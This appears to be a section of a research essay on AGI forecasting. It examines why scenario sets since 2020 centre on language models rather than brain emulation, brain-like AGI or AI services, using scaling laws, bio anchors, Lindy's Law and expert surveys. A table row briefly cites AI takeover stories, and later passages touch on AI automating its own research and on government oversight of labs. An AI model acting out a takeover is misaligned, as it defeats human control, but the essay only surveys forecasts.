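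*How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025), written by Pavel, Ke and colleagues for RAND, an American research organisation, presents eight scenarios. In "Cold War 2", development is spread out and strengthens America's rivals, especially China. In "The New '90s", development is concentrated and the United States pulls ahead. In "The Corked Bottle", the world halts development. RAND's newsletter about the study, *How AI Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025), describes AGI as able to do any intellectual task a human can. Any route could produce such a system, and these three scenarios differ politically.

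Another RAND study, *Algorithmic Advancement in Artificial Intelligence* (Price, Alkire and Ahmadi, 2025), comes closer to making its scenarios depend on the technology. It identifies two advances that large models need. One is better data, which developers might generate artificially or get by pruning what they have. The other is a design that runs more efficiently than the transformer or learns more from each step. In the first of the study's three scenarios, data runs short and small, focused systems dominate the market. In the second, data is plentiful but algorithms cannot make good use of it, so small systems still dominate, although work on large ones continues. In the third, both advances arrive and ever-larger models remain important.

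A technical assumption therefore determines whether the story is about many modest developers or a few very large ones. The range is narrow, however, because all three scenarios concern models that learn from large datasets, and the main question is how big the useful models will be.

Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) is the clearest exception after 2020 because it forecasts that a small group will build AGI without warning, and both parts of that forecast follow from the AGI being brain-like. It fits the selection rule less well than the others because it is one researcher's forecast, not an official scenario or part of a set. It is included here because omitting it would make the change since 2020 look more complete than it was.

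| Work | Date | Routes named | Route that drives the story | What the choice of route changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | 2014 | Five, including emulation | AI of no particular design | Advice on research more than the plot |
| Hanson's *The Age of Em* | 2016 | Emulation and other AI | Emulation | Wages, growth and who has power |
| Barrett and Baum | 2016 | Emulation and several new designs | None in particular | How well review boards work |
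| Drexler | 2019 | Services and single agents | Services | No single AI dominates |
| Takeover stories by Christiano, Critch and others | 2019–2021 | Hardly any | Trained agents of no particular design | Nothing |
| *What 2026 looks like* | 2021 | Language models; doubts in a caveat | Language models with reinforcement learning | Little, because the doubts lead nowhere |
| Cotra | 2022 | One large network trained with human feedback | The same | Where the danger comes from |
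| Government Office for Science | 2023 and 2026 | General-purpose models; new designs in a caveat | General-purpose models | The outlook after 2030 |
| *Situational Awareness* | 2024 | Language models | Language models | No alternative to compare |
| Price and colleagues | 2025 | Transformers and more efficient designs | Depends on the scenario | Whether small or large models dominate |
| Byrnes | 2025 | Brain-like AGI and language models | Brain-like AGI | Who builds it and how much warning there is |
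| Özcan and colleagues | 2025 | General agents and narrower systems | General models that speed up or plateau | Little, because speed and control matter more |
| Pavel and colleagues | 2025 | None that affects the plot | AGI defined by ability | Nothing |
| Hobbs and colleagues | 2026 | Mainly larger versions of current models | The same | Little, because the stories differ in speed |

### Surveys that kept the other routes

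Several policy and research organisations have continued to take routes other than language models seriously, but mostly in surveys of research. A survey can list promising technologies without describing who would build them first or what would happen next.

RAND's *Charting Multiple Courses to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) questions the belief that AGI will emerge from ever-larger language models. According to AEI's *A World with Smart AI but Not Human-Level AI* (2025), RAND's researchers point out that the models sound confident when they are wrong and fail when someone rewords a simple problem. The supply of good text is also limited, and energy is expensive. The researchers recommend a portfolio of language models and other technologies, including brain-inspired computing and neural networks with physics built in. The paper belongs with the surveys because it recommends what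 to fund.

Some doubts of this kind go too far. In RAND's *What to Expect from AI in 2026* (2026), William Marcellino called language models "brittle" and said they could learn patterns from millions of mathematics problems but not do mathematics, although he acknowledged in the same interview that a model can win gold in a mathematics competition.

Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models*, collected the views of leading Chinese scientists for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Huang Tiejun, a former director of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, names three paths to general AI: models built on big data, embodied models trained by reinforcement learning, and brain emulation. Zhu Songchun, who directs another Beijing institute, likens China's achievements in language models to climbing Everest when the goal is to reach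 the Moon. Hannas and colleagues worry that American companies have created a "monoculture" and would be slow to switch if language models failed, while the Chinese state supports several approaches.

Hannas and colleagues present evidence of interest in alternatives to language models, but also of a continuing commitment to language models. A plan that Beijing's city government published in 2023 has a section with five items on general AI. Four concern large models, and one calls for "new paths" such as robots and brain-inspired systems. Hannas and colleagues also searched for research papers, reviewed 63 and picked out 24 that address the weaknesses of language models. Several of these papers try to improve such models, for example by reducing the resources needed to adapt them, rather than replace them.

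A scenario writer could still get a good plot from this study, in which China reaches human-level AI through robots or brain research while American companies are committed to huge data centres. "Slow Burn" describes a similar outlook but does not specify which technology China would use.

In early 2025, the Computing Community Consortium, an American body that promotes computing research, discussed with AI experts what might follow today's neural networks. In *Envisioning Possible Futures for AI Research*, Jensen, Danks and colleagues (2025) describe six possibilities: neurosymbolic, neuromorphic, embodied, multi-agent, human-centred and quantum AI. They point out that earlier approaches, such as symbolic AI and statistical machine learning, also seemed final until other approaches replaced them.

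Embodied AI overlaps with world-model agents, and multi-agent AI overlaps with Drexler's services. Jensen and colleagues use "neuromorphic" differently from Barrett and Baum, to mean chips whose hardware imitates neurons. Such chips could in principle run many kinds of AI. The list does not include whole brain emulation.

Jensen and colleagues describe "futures" that are research programmes. They required each one to be possible but not necessarily likely, and to include a credible way of achieving its aims. They discuss technical obstacles in some detail, such as robots learning slowly from experience and skills learned in simulation often failing in the real world. But they do not say which country or company would benefit, or how a transition might go wrong.

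Maykish, Bajraktari and colleagues (2024), in *AGI Will Arrive in Three Ways*, come a little closer to a plot. They expect AGI to come from larger language models, from new abilities such as memory and planning, and from new hardware, including quantum and neuromorphic computers. A few rich laboratories would lead the work on larger models, while small and medium-sized companies could do well by developing the new abilities. If scaling stopped working, language models would remain useful as the interface between people and other AI systems. But they treat these developments as trends that could combine, and some of the techniques they include are ways of using language models. One is Aschenbrenner's suggestion to have one model plan, another propose solutions and another criticise them.

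### How much has vanished

Emulation is the route that most clearly vanished. It was one of Bostrom's paths, a main branch of Barrett and Baum's tree and the basis of Hanson's book, but it is not central to the story in any of the ten later entries. Services also faded from the stories, though Tomašev and colleagues returned to the idea in 2025 with a "patchwork" of agents.

Brain-like AGI has a more detailed scenario now than it had before 2020, so it has not vanished. Neurosymbolic systems and world-model agents had no earlier role to lose, because neither was the route to advanced AI in any of the earlier works. Both remain prominent in surveys of research.

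How far ahead the scenarios look explains some of the difference. Bostrom asked what might ever lead to superintelligence, whereas the British and OECD sets stop at 2030. Leaving emulation out of a scenario for 2030 is reasonable, and even the earliest date in Byrnes's range for brain-like superintelligence falls just after those sets end. Omitting such routes is harder to defend in works that look further ahead. Cotra was writing about the next 15 to 30 years, which is long enough for another technology to overtake the one she chose.

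## Why the other routes disappeared from scenarios

Six causes could explain why so few scenarios written since 2020 start from anything other than language models. Each would have affected different routes, times and writers, so dates and writers' own statements help to tell the causes apart.

| Possible cause | Which routes should fade | When | In whose writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models worked | All those without comparable results | From 2020, and more after each impressive model | Almost everyone's |
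| Forecasters relied on training compute | Those that need an unknown idea | After September 2020 | Forecasters, and people who use their dates |
| Language-model systems absorbed other methods | All except emulation | As developers added each method, mostly after 2022 | Writers who follow the technology closely |
| Writers expected AI soon and wanted to advise existing companies | The slowest, especially emulation | When expected dates moved closer | Safety and policy writing more than research surveys |
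| Institutions favoured language models | Those without a funder or a home | After changes in money or staff | People who depend on those institutions |
| Habit | Any of them | Last, once few others mentioned them | Even people who think a new kind of AI is possible |

### One route started to work

The simplest explanation is that language models improved predictably while the other routes had little to show. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured how a model's loss, a score for how badly it predicts text, falls as the model grows. For a model with N parameters and plenty of data, the loss follows a power law:

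loss = (constant / N)^α

where α is a small positive number. With an invented α of 0.07, doubling the model's size lowers the loss by about 5%. That is a small gain, but further doublings kept bringing similar ones. The loss followed similar laws for data and compute, and some of the trends held over more than a ten-million-fold range. Details such as the number of layers mattered little within wide limits. A company could therefore estimate how well a much bigger model would predict text before paying for it.

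The results also suggested how to divide a compute budget between model size and training data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the best amount of data as C^0.27, where C is the available compute. With ten times the compute, a developer would train a model 5.4 times as large on only 1.9 times as much text. This recommendation led to very large models such as GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced later in 2020.

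The other routes had no such curve, so nobody could tell a funder how much closer another $10 million would bring a working brain emulation. Even in 2026, the head of the world-model start-up Odyssey told the publication Transformer that general-purpose world models were "sort of GPT-2 equivalents", which puts them roughly where language models were in 2019.

Some forecasters say this kind of evidence changed their minds. *Updating my AI timelines* describes how using language models, including ChatGPT, showed that a supposed barrier was about as hard as tasks the models were already learning to do. Such accounts link the models' success to the attention they got.

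It is less clear why scenarios had to drop the alternatives. The scaling laws show that one kind of network improves with size, but they can't show that no other kind would do better. Byrnes points out in *Foom & Doom 1* that the 2020 paper has different curves for transformers and for an older design, the LSTM. A new learning algorithm could have yet another curve. Scenario sets are also supposed to contain contrasting possibilities, so good results for one route justify making it the main scenario, but not the only one.

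### Forecasts that needed a trend

*Draft report on AI timelines* (Cotra, 2020) gave forecasters a way to use the growth in compute to estimate when "transformative AI" would arrive, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. It estimates how much compute it would take to train a network comparable to a human brain, and when somebody could afford that much. Cotra posted it on 18 September 2020, while working at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research.

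A much simplified version of the calculation is

years to wait = log(compute needed / compute used now) / log(yearly growth)

Compute here means "effective" compute, which counts better algorithms as extra computing power. Astral Codex Ten's February 2026 review, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, puts the gap at about twelve orders of magnitude. According to the review, Cotra expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it actually grew 10.7-fold. At those rates, the formula gives waits of about 22 and 12 years. Cotra's full model had uncertain inputs and growth that slowed over time, and her median date was about 2050.

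This formula can't account for a missing idea, because nobody knows how much compute the idea would need or how fast researchers are approaching it. One of Cotra's estimates did come close to Byrnes's route. It assumed that a machine could learn with as little compute as a brain uses over some 30 years of life, about 10^24 operations. She gave it a weight of only 5%, because it implied that developers could already build transformative AI or very soon would. Her reason doesn't address Byrnes's view that researchers have enough compute but lack the algorithm.

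Cotra also noted that a cheaper route might produce transformative AI sooner. Her example was Drexler's services, which had been the subject of a whole scenario a year earlier, in 2019. She judged that this and other reasons for an earlier date roughly cancelled the reasons for delay, and rounded the model's median from 2052 to 2050.

In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run Open Philanthropy, acknowledged that the biological anchors method "acts as if" developers will build transformative AI through brute-force trial and error. He said they almost certainly won't. He accepted that a completely different paradigm, perhaps inspired by neuroscience, might appear, but saw no particular reason to expect one within 15 years. He still found the method useful for judging which dates would be surprising.

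It is well documented that the leading forecast gave unknown ideas little weight, and that at least one of its main supporters knew this. The forecast's effect on scenario writers is harder to establish. Epoch AI reports, on anecdotal evidence, that Cotra's work informed AI governance and probably had a major influence on safety researchers, but no scenario writer is on record as dropping a route because of it.

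Yudkowsky objected that a paradigm shift would make the calculation obsolete. According to Astral Codex Ten, no such shift had happened by early 2026, and better algorithms had produced much the same effect as extra compute. This probably made it easier for forecasters to keep ignoring other paradigms.

The method cannot explain why emulation disappeared from scenarios, however, because there were forecast dates for emulation too. The 2008 roadmap estimated these dates from trends in computing power, much as Cotra did later. The problem for emulation was that the dates were late. Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote the roadmap, has given a median of 2064 for the technology's arrival, according to the FAQ page *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?*

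### Methods that moved into language models

Some routes may have faded because language-model developers took over their methods. The clearest case is reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method behind DeepMind's best-known early work. According to Transformer, DeepMind and Google's other AI laboratory hurried to catch up after OpenAI commercialised language models with ChatGPT, and reinforcement learning became a growing part of language-model training. Developers have also connected language models to search engines and proof checkers, and Meta has connected one to a video-prediction model. A writer who includes a language model with these additions may think the other routes are covered. Greenblatt, in a comment on *Foom & Doom 1*, expects developers to combine early versions of any new paradigm with language models. If they do, a scenario that extends existing trends already allows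 for new paradigms.

Services similarly stopped being treated as a separate route, at least in Karnofsky's writing. In *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1*, he imagines some AIs writing scientific papers, others judging them, and "manager" AIs allocating the work. This is close to Drexler's model. But Karnofsky defines his subject as whatever can automate scientific progress, whether that is one system or many, so the choice between an agent and a set of services is a detail.

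The dates suggest that the other routes rarely disappeared because language models had absorbed their methods. Most scenarios had settled on general trained systems by 2022, but reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers became important to language models only around 2024. Brain emulation disappeared most completely, although it is the one route that has not been absorbed. Absorption better explains why neurosymbolic systems and AI services have not returned to scenarios.

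Treating language models as covering the other routes can also hide differences that matter to a plot. Byrnes's warnings are mainly about machines that learn only from reward, so a story about a language model trained partly by reward does not cover his case.

### Short deadlines and existing companies

People who expect advanced AI within a few years have little reason to write about a technology that is decades away. In August 2022, Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* raised her estimates to a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2030 and 60% by 2050. She also wrote that very short timelines had become "a lot more common and salient" on LessWrong and in parts of the machine-learning community. ChatGPT came out almost four months later, so specialists' timelines had started to shorten before most of the public had used such a system.

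Short timelines should remove emulation from scenarios before the other routes, and they fit its disappearance better than any other cause does. In Karnofsky's 2021 account, advanced AI speeds up science, and this soon leads to copied minds, which he calls "digital people". Hanson had placed copied minds before advanced AI. Karnofsky still took emulation seriously, but as a result of advanced AI rather than a route to it.

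The effect of short timelines is hard to separate from the success of language models. A reader of Byrnes's essay remarked that this success is the only reason anyone has very short timelines. Astral Codex Ten puts most current estimates between the late 2020s and the 2040s, with later dates coming mainly from people who expect today's methods to fail. A writer who sets a scenario in 2029 will therefore usually base it on language models.

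Some writers deliberately limit themselves to near futures. Strategists who built on Cotra's 2022 scenario called this "nearcasting". They ask what people should do if transformative AI arrives soon, in a world much like today's and through methods like those laboratories already use. They allow for designs better than the transformer but keep the basic paradigm. They focus on such a future mainly because it is easier to picture in detail and because people would have little time to react to it, which makes thinking about it early especially valuable.

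The second reason applies just as well to Byrnes's scenario, in which people would have even less time to react.

Writers may also choose language models because readers care about them. Byrnes complains that campaigners talk too much about these models, but in a footnote to *Foom & Doom 1* he imagines them replying that they warned about unspecified future AI for decades and hardly anyone listened until the warnings were about systems people could see. He has no real answer to this. Governments are also easier to advise about companies they can already name, though the evidence that this influenced the official scenario sets is circumstantial.

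### Funders, employers and a closed institute

Funding could also have reduced the number of routes that scenarios covered. In 2022, Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* put Open Philanthropy's funds at $20 billion, probably most of the money in AI safety, and noted that the foundation had asked Cotra for her forecast. Researchers who wanted grants from the foundation might have adopted its assumptions.

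In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky (2025) accuses Open Philanthropy of letting mistaken views control its grants and asks insiders for evidence against this. A researcher whose centre had received Open Philanthropy money replied that the funder's staff worked hard to avoid such influence, and that one had refused to state an opinion in case grantees adopted it. The researcher agreed that many people deferred to Open Philanthropy, but thought this was more because its staff had a reputation for thinking well than because of its money.

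Both sides argued about how soon AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be. Neither showed that the funder turned down work on emulation or brain-like AGI because of its route to advanced AI, so that part of the explanation is conjecture.

Writers' employers may matter too. Byrnes says that almost everyone at OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind, Open Philanthropy, the research centres GovAI and CSET, and the government AI security institutes expects language models to lead smoothly to superintelligence. Staff at the companies have language models to study and urgent problems with them to solve, so their jobs probably affected what they wrote. But his list is too sweeping, because CSET published the 2025 study of Chinese alternatives to language models.

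The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which Bostrom directed, published work on two of the missing routes, the 2008 emulation roadmap and Drexler's report on services. The university closed the institute in April 2024, too late to have caused a change that was clear by 2022. A freeze on its hiring and fundraising, which began in 2020, fits the dates better and may have prevented follow-up work, but there is no direct evidence that it stopped a particular project on emulation or services. Hanson, who wrote the most detailed emulation scenario, worked in the United States, and a new survey of brain emulation appeared in 2025 without the institute's involvement.

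### A possibility that people forget

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes writes that many researchers who focus on language models readily agree, when asked, that AI algorithms might change in important ways before superintelligence, but answer any other question about the future of AI as if no such change will happen. This habit could keep other routes out of scenarios even when nobody has rejected them.

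One reader's response supports him. The essay surprised this reader, although many of its points were old. The reader explained that with everyone discussing dangers from language models, as in *AI 2027*, it had been easy to forget about other kinds of AGI. A prominent scenario can apparently narrow the thinking of people who already know the alternatives.

One person's admission cannot show how common the habit is. Byrnes's figure of over 95% of people in AI safety and governance is his own estimate, not a survey result, and it is about what they expect rather than what they forget. In a small count in 2025, he scrolled through 20 posts on the Alignment Forum, a site for safety research, before finding one that wasn't about today's language models and didn't assume they would scale to superintelligence.

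If half of all posts had been about other kinds of AI, the chance of 20 in a row about language models would have been 0.5^20, or about one in a million. Even if 85% had been about language models, the chance would have been only 0.85^20, or 4%. So the true share of posts about language models was probably high, unless similar posts happened to appear together that day. But he counted research posts, not scenarios, and he has no earlier count to compare with. Counting the same forum's posts for each year since 2018 would show whether the change followed the scaling laws, ChatGPT or neither.

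Habit also can't be the whole explanation, because something must first have made language models the obvious choice. The most likely causes are the models' success and the short timelines that followed from it. People who relied on compute trends and nearcasting then had reasons to set other paradigms aside temporarily, and habit may explain why so few returned to them.

### Where the five routes stand now

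No experiment has shown that any of the five routes cannot lead to advanced AI, though events have overturned some of Hanson's and Drexler's assumptions.

Language models have largely absorbed the neurosymbolic and services routes. They now use proof checkers and other symbolic tools, and companies sell one general model as many specialised products. Some work remains separate, including program-search systems without neural networks and proposals for markets of agents with different owners. A scenario about either would still have different actors from those in *AI 2027*.

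Emulation has stalled as a way of reaching advanced AI first. Researchers are making progress with flies, fish and mice, but far too slowly to catch up with language models. A stalled technology can still recover. Transformer describes how Frank Rosenblatt designed the perceptron, an early neural network, in the late 1950s, and how most researchers had turned to hand-written rules by 1971. All large language models now descend from the neural network approach those researchers abandoned.

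Brain-like AGI is mostly unexamined. Byrnes has described in detail how it might arrive, and critics have found serious weaknesses in his account, but no group has built a set of scenarios around the disagreement. There is also no system to test. Scenario writers leave it out mainly because nobody can predict when it will arrive and because language models are easier to study, but neither reason is evidence that it won't work.

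World-model agents are the hardest route to classify. Large companies already use video prediction alongside language models, so part of the route has been absorbed, but LeCun's central proposal, an agent that plans by predicting costs, is still separate. None of the official scenario sets follows what would happen if such an agent overtook language models.

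## How likely a change of route is, and who would make it

Scott Alexander argued in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (May 2026) that a change of route would hardly affect when advanced AI arrives. If he is right, leaving the other routes out of a scenario may do little harm. He was answering people who say that AGI is too far off to worry about because language models can never become AGI and a "new paradigm" is needed. For the sake of argument, he grants that a new paradigm is necessary and asks how big a step it would have to be.

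Alexander expects AGI to use neural networks, because the brain is one. He thinks it will probably also use deep learning, the modern way of training networks with many layers. He notes that LeCun and Marcus usually say the field went wrong later, with the transformer. So the missing advance might be about as big as the transformer was in 2017, or at most as big as deep learning was around 2010.

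### Estimating the wait

To guess how long such a step would take, Alexander uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb by which something that has lasted a certain time will probably last about as long again. Let T be the number of years since the last step of a given size, and suppose that today is a random moment in the gap between that step and the next. The share of the gap that has already passed is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If the next step comes t years from now, that share is T/(T + t), and so

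chance of waiting longer than t years = T / (T + t)

The chance is 75% when t = T/3, which means the next step has a 25% chance of arriving by then. It is 50% when t = T, and 25% when t = 3T. For four steps on Alexander's list of landmarks, this gives:

| Last step of that size | Years since | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning, 2024 | 2 | 8 months | 2 years | 6 years |
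| Transformer, 2017 | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| Deep learning, 2010 | 16 | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |
| Multi-layer networks, 1967 | 59 | 20 years | 59 years | 177 years |

Alexander gives figures only for the transformer and deep learning. He concludes that even someone who thinks AGI needs another step that big should give it a 25% chance of happening within three to five years. People who think language models are enough expect AGI at about the same time.

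The choice of landmark matters a lot. If Byrnes is right that the brain learns by a very different algorithm, the missing step could be bigger than deep learning, and the closest comparison might be 1967. The list also shows how rough the rule is. In 1970 it would have given even odds of another big step by 1973, but the next one on the list came in 2010. In 2009, a year before deep learning took off, it would have given even odds of a big step by 2051. The next big step also may not be the one AGI needs.

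Alexander thinks the wait will be shorter than the rule suggests, because the number of AI researchers is growing unusually fast and AIs will soon add to it. If the field grew by 20% a year (an invented figure) and the rule were applied to researcher-years instead of calendar years, the 25% point for a transformer-sized step would fall from three years to about 16 months. But many of the new researchers work on language models, and if the number looking for something else has stayed the same, the 25% point is still three years. Alexander calls the rule "a useful upper bound", which is too strong, since the same rule gives a one-in-four chance of waiting more than 27 years.

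His other argument is that forecasters can keep extrapolating from language models even if these models stop improving. In the past, he says, when larger systems stopped giving better results under one paradigm, a new paradigm let scaling continue. If language models stopped improving, laboratories would spend a few months trying the proposals they already have, and progress would resume where it left off. Most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went into scaling up, and the chips for that now exist.

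He is probably right about the chips, especially if the new approach needs less computing power. The "few months" is harder to believe, because the right idea would have to be among the existing proposals, and his own rule gives a median wait of nine years or more.

### A similar date but a different story

Byrnes's dates are not very different from Alexander's. He expects superintelligence in probably 5 to 25 years, and Alexander's rule gives a 74% chance of a transformer-sized step within 25 years. They differ mostly about what happens once the new paradigm appears:

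| Question | Alexander | Byrnes |
|---|---|---|
| How fast is progress after the change? | About the old rate | Superintelligence within two years |
| Who can build the new AI? | Leading laboratories that bet on it | Tens of thousands of groups |
| How do the safety problems change? | He doesn't discuss it | They become much harder |

Suppose trends in language models point to superintelligence in 2033, but the models stall in 2030 and a small group's new algorithm reaches superintelligence in 2034. The forecast would be wrong by only a year, but a government that had relied on it would have spent those years inspecting large data centres and testing language models, and would not have inspected the small group.

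Alexander's claim that the need for a new paradigm is no reason to relax is therefore compatible with Byrnes's claim that a new paradigm would change what people should prepare for. But Alexander expects progress to return to the old trend, while Byrnes expects a jump. A scenario writer who accepts only Alexander's dates can keep the timetable of a language-model story, but still has to ask who builds the AI and how much warning people get.

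### What experts expect

Sceptics of language models most often quote a figure from a March 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), in which 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. Van der Weij notes in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* that the sample was 475 people, 67% of them academics and 19% from companies. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions about, and AAAI (2025) warns of the resulting bias for embodied AI, which only 31% chose. If a similar share answered the questions on AGI, the 76% is a share of about 150 people.

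The wording also limited respondents to judging whether scaling up would be enough. They gave no date and did not say how large any missing idea was, so someone who expects AGI in 2030 from a language model with a new kind of memory could have answered "very unlikely".

Some of the reasons behind the answers are also out of date. Brodsky's *Beyond big models* reports that Francesca Rossi, who led the study, complained at the time that models which could solve olympiad problems still failed at simple arithmetic. Models have since settled famous open problems. Other weaknesses on the panel's list are less dated. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* mentions long-term planning, learning continuously and remembering particular events.

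Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has a nearly identical list. In January 2026 he said that AGI was one or two breakthroughs away, according to Stellar Moments' *Demis Hassabis* (2026). *Demis Hassabis AGI 框架与判断* (2026), a Chinese summary of his interviews, reports that by May he saw only a 50% chance that one or two key breakthroughs were still missing. He was almost certain that pretraining, learning from human ratings and written reasoning would be part of the final design. In another interview summarised by Stellar Moments, he put the number of missing breakthroughs at "less than five".

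Hassabis's 50% is therefore too high as an estimate for a change of route, because he expects the missing ideas to join language models rather than replace them. It is still useful as an upper figure. Combined with Alexander's rule, it gives a rough picture of the end of 2030, four years away:

| Situation at the end of 2030 | Chance |
|---|---|
| Language models never needed a big new idea | 50% |
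| They needed one, and somebody has found it | 10–15% |
| They needed one, and nobody has found it | 35–40% |

The ranges depend on whether the missing idea is as big as deep learning or the transformer. Both inputs are weak, since one is an executive's guess and the other is a rule that uses no information about AI except a few dates. Still, the table suggests a gap in the scenario sets. They include stories in which language models succeed and stories in which progress stalls, but no developed story in which a new idea arrives in time. A 10–15% chance would justify making that one scenario in a set of eight. By 2040 the same calculation gives 23–30%, so the omission is more serious in scenarios that look further ahead.

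### Could language models find their successor?

All these estimates would change if language models discovered the next kind of AI. Companies already use them for a good deal of AI research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) says the company now has an "automated research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. For each day OpenAI's research staff work, its agents work the equivalent of 3.1 eight-hour days. The company aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

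People still decide what the agents should work on. High-level planning makes up a minimal share of what the agents write. In over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, someone had to step in at least once. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* also describes handing a growing share of AI development to AI, but says that a system able to design its own successor without help does not exist yet and is "not inevitable".

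This fits Byrnes's main reason for doubt. In *Foom & Doom 1* he gives the example of an AI that writes a business plan, founds a company and grows it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue without human help. He compares existing AIs to people who could do only parts of such a job and needed angels to assign tasks and keep the project on track. Inventing a new paradigm is the same sort of project, because nobody can divide it into well-defined tasks beforehand.

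His other reason is that language models get their abilities from imitation. Children who grow up without a grammatical language invent one, as deaf children in Nicaragua did with their sign language, but a language model trained on no grammatical text would not. The comparison shows that brains learn differently, but not that a model trained on all of science cannot add to it. The AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, for instance, relied on a completely new construction.

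The best direct measurement of research ability is Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal*, in which Claude Opus 5.5 chose experiments more efficiently than the best human experts. Both models and people had up to 40 hours on one H100 chip per attempt.

If the expert reaches a certain score after 40 hours and the model reaches it after 20, the model has a compute multiplier of 2. Opus 5.5 averages 2.3, with a 95% range from 1.15 to 4.37. The multiplier of the best models has doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. The quality of the final results has improved more steadily, doubling about every 15 months throughout, so the recent acceleration is in how quickly models reach a good result.

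The strongest human experts repeated experiments to check whether an improvement was luck, but the models rarely did. In real research the scoring method is often hidden. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid it on four tasks, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although four tasks are too few to be sure of the drop.

More important for a change of route, the models in the test work on assigned problems and never choose their own. A language model also sorted 540 of the models' submissions by originality and found none with a component new to the research literature, but the human experts' submissions contained none either. The tasks reward tuning and combining known methods, so they are a poor test of whether models or people can invent new ones.

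Even a very low rate of invention might be enough for a change of route. If one submission in a thousand contained something new, there would still be a 58% chance that a sample of 540 contained nothing new. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, about a thirtieth of the cost of a human attempt. At that rate of invention, a company could spend $28 million on 100,000 attempts and expect about a hundred new ideas. Most would be useless, and the main difficulty would be recognising a good idea that at first performed worse than existing methods.

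Other tests from 2026 suggest that models are bad at this kind of judgment:

- For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety proposals was better. Anthropic's Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50% and the researchers' own estimated agreement was 77%.
- Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, had models write research proposals from the literature up to 2025 and compared them with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches.
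- Chen (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, found that models' ideas cover a narrower range than people's.
- In political science, Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models design better studies than a leading researcher's published ones, but mostly fail to choose better questions.

*TASTE* and *IdeaTaste* reward agreement with other researchers, so a proposal for a new paradigm might score badly on both, as neural networks probably would have in 1971.

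Hassabis takes a middle position. When Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, stressed AI that builds better AI, Hassabis replied that he could see this working for coding and mathematics, but that nobody knows whether AI can take over the whole process. If AI cannot find the missing ingredients, such as continual learning, people will have to, according to Stellar Moments. The evidence favours this view over Byrnes's claim that language models will always be ordinary tools. Language models already choose experiments well once somebody has set the problem, and the main uncertainty is whether they will learn to set the problem themselves.

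### The existing laboratories again

If language models discover the approach that replaces them, this will most likely happen at the companies that *AI 2027* is about. They have the most agents and chips, as well as models that nobody else can use. The scenario would then start with language models and change route partway through, much as *AI 2027* does when its AIs start borrowing from the human brain. In that case, governments that monitored only these companies would still be monitoring the ones that made the change.

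They would still need to see inside the companies, because the discovery might happen months before any product. One warning sign could come from records OpenAI already keeps. It sorts its agents' work into six phases, and the first is deciding what to work on. If the agents' share of that phase rose sharply, the company would be relying on AI to choose its research directions. OpenAI says laws should require companies to publicly track their progress toward self-improving AI.

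Restrictions on language models could also push the same companies toward other routes. In August 2026, OpenAI limited where staff could run its Astra model because of early evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the number of chips allocated to reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59%, and work on other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. This other work was on existing kinds of model, but under a longer restriction some of it could be on a new kind that the rules did not cover.

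The laboratories' advantage would be smaller if publicly available models were good enough for the search, since many companies could afford $28 million. The advantage might also disappear after the discovery if the new kind of AI needed as little computing power as Byrnes expects, because a thief would then need only the algorithm and a few chips.
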